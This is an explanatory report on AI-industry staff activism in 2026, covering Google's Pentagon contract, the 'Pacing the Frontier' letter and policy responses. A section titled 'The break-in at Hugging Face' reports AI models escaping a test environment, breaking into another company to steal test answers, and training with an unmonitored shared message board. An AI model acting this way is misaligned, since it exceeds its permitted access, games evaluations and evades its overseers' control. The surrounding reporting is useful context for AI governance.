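Timing is the explanation for the different outcomes with the clearest evidence. In 2018 the staff were objecting to a contract already under way, and Google could give in simply by not renewing it. The organisers had weeks to embarrass executives, and some employees resigned before Google decided. In 2026 the public campaign had a few hours, and the best-known resignations came after Google had signed, too late to influence the decision.

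But Google's leaders had plenty of warning. More than 100 DeepMind employees had signed an internal letter against weapons work, and Turner had been lobbying since February. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page alternative contract, which experts in military law had praised. Junior policy staff reviewed it, but senior staff never replied. Google could also have renegotiated afterwards, as OpenAI did within three days, but it has not announced any change.

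The low number of signatures is harder to interpret. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and the social network where the 2018 protest began. Google also told staff almost nothing about the new contract. Both would have kept the list short even if staff disliked military work as much as ever. Yet Google's workers can still organise on a large scale, since more than 4,500 of them signed a petition in July for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Perhaps fewer of them now object to military contracts, but no one has surveyed them with the same question in both years.

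Money explains less of Google's decision to give up Maven than it first seems to. People often attribute the decision to the contract's small size, $9 million, but Google hoped the work would bring in $250 million a year. That is more than the entire $200 million ceiling that Reuters reported for deals like the 2026 one, and Alphabet now takes in $200 million about every four hours. The prospect of later contracts may have mattered more in 2026 than the deal itself, since the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 fiscal year, but Maven was also a way into a larger market.

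There is some evidence that a weaker labour market has reduced employees' influence. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs and the hope that AI will replace engineers have taken away much of it. The most sought-after researchers still have plenty. In a single week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google has offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

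In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner explains that he therefore expected Google to ignore a petition or the loss of 100 ordinary engineers, but to listen if a few people it could not replace were ready to leave. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a personal pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered more than 250 DeepMind signatures asking Dean to fight the deal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign over Google's own contract.

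Turner is guessing about what Dean said in private and whether a threat would have worked. But Dean evidently had bargaining power, since he said that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and three colleagues, who left in August to found a company. Nobody has shown that Dean left because of the Pentagon contract, which was more than three months old by then.

Fear of dismissal probably kept some names off the list. Google fired dozens of people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus in April 2024. It had already dismissed Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, after she sent colleagues an email that it called inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* describes the episode. A third of the 2026 signers wanted anonymity, so they were clearly worried about dismissal, though neither case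 proves that fear changed the result.

Rivals' willingness to do the work is a weaker explanation, because Google had such rivals in 2018 too. Amazon and Microsoft already had similar contracts, and Kim often heard the argument that "If we don't build it, someone else will," as Palantir then did. In 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted nearly the same terms for competing models, so a refusal by Google would have inconvenienced the Pentagon less than in 2018.

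Government pressure was new, since the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on two limits. Google seems to have asked for similar limits and got unenforceable versions, as one would expect if it feared the same treatment. But Google had been rebuilding its military business since at least 2022 and dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Anthropic dispute, so the pressure explains the weak terms better than it explains why Google wanted the contract.

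Google's leaders had also made up their minds by 2026. In 2018 they told staff that military work was a "gray area" and that they were "still trying to figure out where the ethical line is". They held three two-hour meetings so that anyone in the company could argue with them, and had no published policy to defend. By 2026 they had written a policy, worked under it and deleted the part that the protesters cared about, so that year's signers were asking them to reverse a strategy.

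## The July 2026 request for tools to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, staff at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needs them. It had more than 1,100 names when it appeared and about 1,350 by early August. Many senior managers signed it, whereas the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April had wanted something their managers did not. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter.

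### A brake for possible later use

The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said governments and companies may need more time, but each is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma between AI companies, and the signers are themselves part of it. They complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

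The request is a single sentence that does not specify the tools, a deadline, or an agency to do the work. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted any limits to be based on measured risk, not arbitrary thresholds. Song called pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world may never need, but argued that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

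The signers were not yet asking the companies to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Headline writers often missed this. ABC7, for example, ran a CNN wire story on the letter under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had written beside his signature that current progress was not yet dangerous.

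### Counting and checking the names

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list that a programmer published on launch day, lists 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from other companies. About 84 percent of the names on the list in early August were there on the first day, so the organisers had probably gathered most of them privately. That would also have given pranksters less opportunity than they had with the 2023 pause letter.

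Nolan, Axios and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* did not explain how the organisers checked signatures. Many of the prominent signatures are easy to confirm in other ways. Anthropic announced that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, and others, such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said themselves that they had signed.

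The entry "Roon", listed as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, looks like a joke but is the online name of a real employee. The employee says they signed with their real name, and the organisers changed it because they thought the pseudonym was "cooler", according to a post quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. At least one person was therefore reading the entries. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Readers could see little more than an employer for these signers and had to trust the organisers.

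Andrew Trask, also quoted by thezvi, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in the comments. Using akrolsmir's slightly lower counts would change each share by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The staff totals are less reliable because they come from LinkedIn, where former employees may not have updated their profiles and some current ones have no profile.

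The Google figure is the weakest because the signers included people from Google Cloud and other divisions, while the headcount of 10,219 can cover only a small part of Alphabet, roughly DeepMind. Alphabet has about 190,000 employees, and the 199 signers are about 0.1 percent of them.

Even Anthropic's share is far below the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed in 2023, but the 2026 signers, unlike OpenAI's, weren't threatening to leave. The nine in ten Anthropic employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have seen it. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

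### What the senior names added

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did his counterparts Shengjia Zhao at Meta and Jared Kaplan at Anthropic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only chief executive among the twenty names at the top of the list. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, were on the list within two days.

Some signatories have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Whether AI is close to automating AI research depends largely on unreleased models and on how researchers spend their days. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, commented that the models do more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". A recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta also signed.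 Their signatures count equally in the total but are much weaker evidence about the state of AI research.

Senior signers can also act on their own advice. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," as The Next Web reported. The letter argues that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. That is a good reason for Amodei not to halt Anthropic's research, but it doesn't excuse him from smaller steps, such as letting inspectors in. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, similarly said when he signed that he wanted the labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government got involved.

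A chief executive's signature affects what employees' signatures mean. At Anthropic, employees knew or could soon see that their chief executive agreed, so signing was safe and perhaps expected. Signing was riskier at Meta. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An engineer who signed by name at Meta may therefore have needed more conviction than one at Anthropic, although Zhao's signature offered some protection.

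### Why Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it

Both companies endorsed the letter soon after it appeared. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was unlikely to face a demand it couldn't accept. He also said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, Axios reported, so at least some of the officials the signers hoped to persuade had already heard the argument. Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide on 4 June, so it had little to decide.

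OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that "at some point in the future" AI may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute had challenged an equally vague "at some point." The 2026 signers did not press OpenAI for a date, which made the text easier for the company to accept.

As with the 2023 extinction statement, the companies could endorse the text and carry on as before. But this time OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools, so critics can later check what it contributed.

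### The case for a modest request

Several signers hoped mainly to create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can all see that the others want to slow down. Largely because of the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed *A Right to Warn*, raised his estimate of the chance that the world will handle AI sensibly. thezvi was also more hopeful, partly because so many people were willing to sign.

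Supporters also liked that the government could do what they asked. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. People could also sign without having decided whether a slowdown would ever be a good idea. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan made in advance to one improvised in an emergency.

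The signers' comments show that they agreed on little else. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dylan Moore, who worked in robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was so wary of governments that he called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

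Some of these disagreements were visible in comments beside the names, although only 76 people had commented when the list had 1,171 names. Many of those people would probably disagree with one another once someone proposed an actual limit.

### Soft wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, reviewed the text clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but accused the signers of playing down the danger. They open by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of killing everyone on it, the authorities would close it, and nobody would introduce the subject by promising better commutes.

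Soares's most useful criticism was of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean today's problems, such as models escaping from test environments, whereas many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. If so, the letter created less common knowledge than its supporters hoped, because everyone can see that a thousand employees are worried but not how badly they think things could go.

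Soares also doubted that better security or oversight would restrain AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi preferred that wording but thought many of the signers would have declined to sign if the statement had said "stop". McCoy, at least, probably would have declined, since they wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping". Still, Soares was glad the statement existed, and praised its clear warning about automated research and its direct request for help.

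### Self-interest, China and international control

Other critics saw the letter as an attempt by the leading labs to keep competitors out. Rules that require expensive tests are easier for Anthropic or OpenAI to meet than for a small company. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, rejected this charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signer he knew was sincere.

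That is a fair defence of the engineers, but a company can mean what it says and still profit from it, as Sat Singh argued in an essay for the newsletter sunshinefm. The letter contains no rules that would favour anyone, but large companies will have a chance to seek an advantage when officials design the tools.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort because of this concern. Dean Ball, a signer at OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. O'Callahan argued that China's government has as much interest in controlling AI as anyone else. He added that China's leading labs publish their models, so outsiders would notice if the releases stopped. But a lab could keep publishing ordinary models while secretly training a better one, so regular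 releases can't replace inspection.

Some people feared the opposite, that international control would work too well. thezvi described critics who cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for cooperation. A few signers shared a milder version of this worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse. The Trump administration objected that international rules would hold the United States back against China. A reader of thezvi's post expected this objection to be decisive, and noted that staff letters tend to work when they pressure the staff's own managers.

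### The letter on open models

On 24 July, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a coalition of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending models that anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open models let many researchers look for flaws.

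Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, warning that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than those made in the United States. It said it had never called for a ban on open models.

OpenAI supported both letters, which are compatible because one concerns the release of finished models and the other the speed of developing new ones. But releasing open models would make a slowdown harder to carry out. Once a company has published a model, it can't stop others from building on it, so a slowdown would have to cover everyone with enough chips to do so. The signers of the open-models letter also defended distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. A lab that hadn't agreed to slow down could use distillation to catch up with those that had.

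The number of letters published in one week prompted a parody called "Open Letter on Open Letters". Singh joked that an open letter creates a coalition "for the price of a Google Doc". He thought a thousand people could usually agree only that somebody should look into a problem, leaving a future working group to settle who decides. That describes the July request well, although its signers were deliberately asking for a common first step.

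### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of what followed the letter could have happened without it, because OpenAI had disclosed a frightening incident a week earlier, on 21 July. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

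The break-in had an immediate effect that the letter did not. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt. thezvi, who had thought a deliberate slowdown premature, wrote after the break-in that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models' behaviour.

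The incident probably also brought in signatures. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the letter. But it probably did not prompt the letter, which concerns automated research and does not mention Hugging Face. Anthropic had also been asking for a pause mechanism since June, and a week would have been little time to agree on a text with staff at several companies and collect more than a thousand names. The organisers more likely started earlier and published when people were unusually ready to listen.

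In August, people also learned that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and had noticed this only after the break-in. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi wrote that many people became far more alarmed as they learned this. The new facts about OpenAI explain the shift in their opinions that month at least as well as the signatures do.

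### The response in Washington

On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for testing whether new models pose cybersecurity risks. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes the framework as already finished, so officials must have begun it before the letter came out a week earlier. The letter's signers had tried to link their request to this sort of policy by describing the request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

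Five Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, wrote a letter that day criticising the administration's standards for judging models, which they called opaque. Sen. Warner's office (2026) described the letter as a response to the administration's "haphazard" treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials had recently made OpenAI delay the full release of one model, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. The senators had enough reason to complain without a petition from AI staff, and they also wanted to protect the American lead in AI.

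Congressman Ted Lieu is a clearer case of a politician using the letter. The Next Web reported that he linked it to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". The letter gave Lieu a better argument for the bill but did not produce it. Another of thezvi's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public signal gives them "cover" for a wider range of actions.

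### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

Amodei signed a request for the option to slow down, and less than seven weeks later he asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the other large companies backed the call.

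The title of Amodei's essay repeats the letter's phrase, which is the most visible sign of the letter's influence. His first reason for changing his mind, though, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The letter may have made it easier for him to say so in public, because he already knew that senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed a text about the same danger. But Anthropic had endorsed the idea of pacing before any of them signed, so even the phrase may have come as much from the company as from the letter.

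Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by the end of January 2027.

Auditors would be useful in a verified slowdown, so the accord could supply part of what the letter's signers wanted. But the signers had asked for an international effort, and the accord was between one government and six American companies. Better internal controls also look more like a remedy for the break-in, which OpenAI had been slow to trace to its own tests. The one conspicuous absence from the staff letter, according to thezvi, was xAI. Its owner, SpaceX, did join the accord, evidently giving the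 president's invitation more weight than an appeal from other companies' employees.

### Measuring a frontier that kept accelerating

The companies did some of the preparation themselves. Amodei wanted independent evaluators working inside the labs, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes in its summary of that summer's debate. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Schulman had asked for these voluntary steps in July, but Amodei's September proposal and the break-in explain them more directly than the letter does.

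Development did not slow in the meantime. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with AI research, the process the signers had warned about.

On 4 December Kaplan, who had signed the letter, published the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* for Anthropic. He wrote that recent gains in what models can do have come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic's models needed. If he is right, a limit on the size of training runs would be easy to define but would leave much of the progress unaffected. Governments would have to measure what the models can do, as Song had argued in July, which would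 require regular access to unreleased models.
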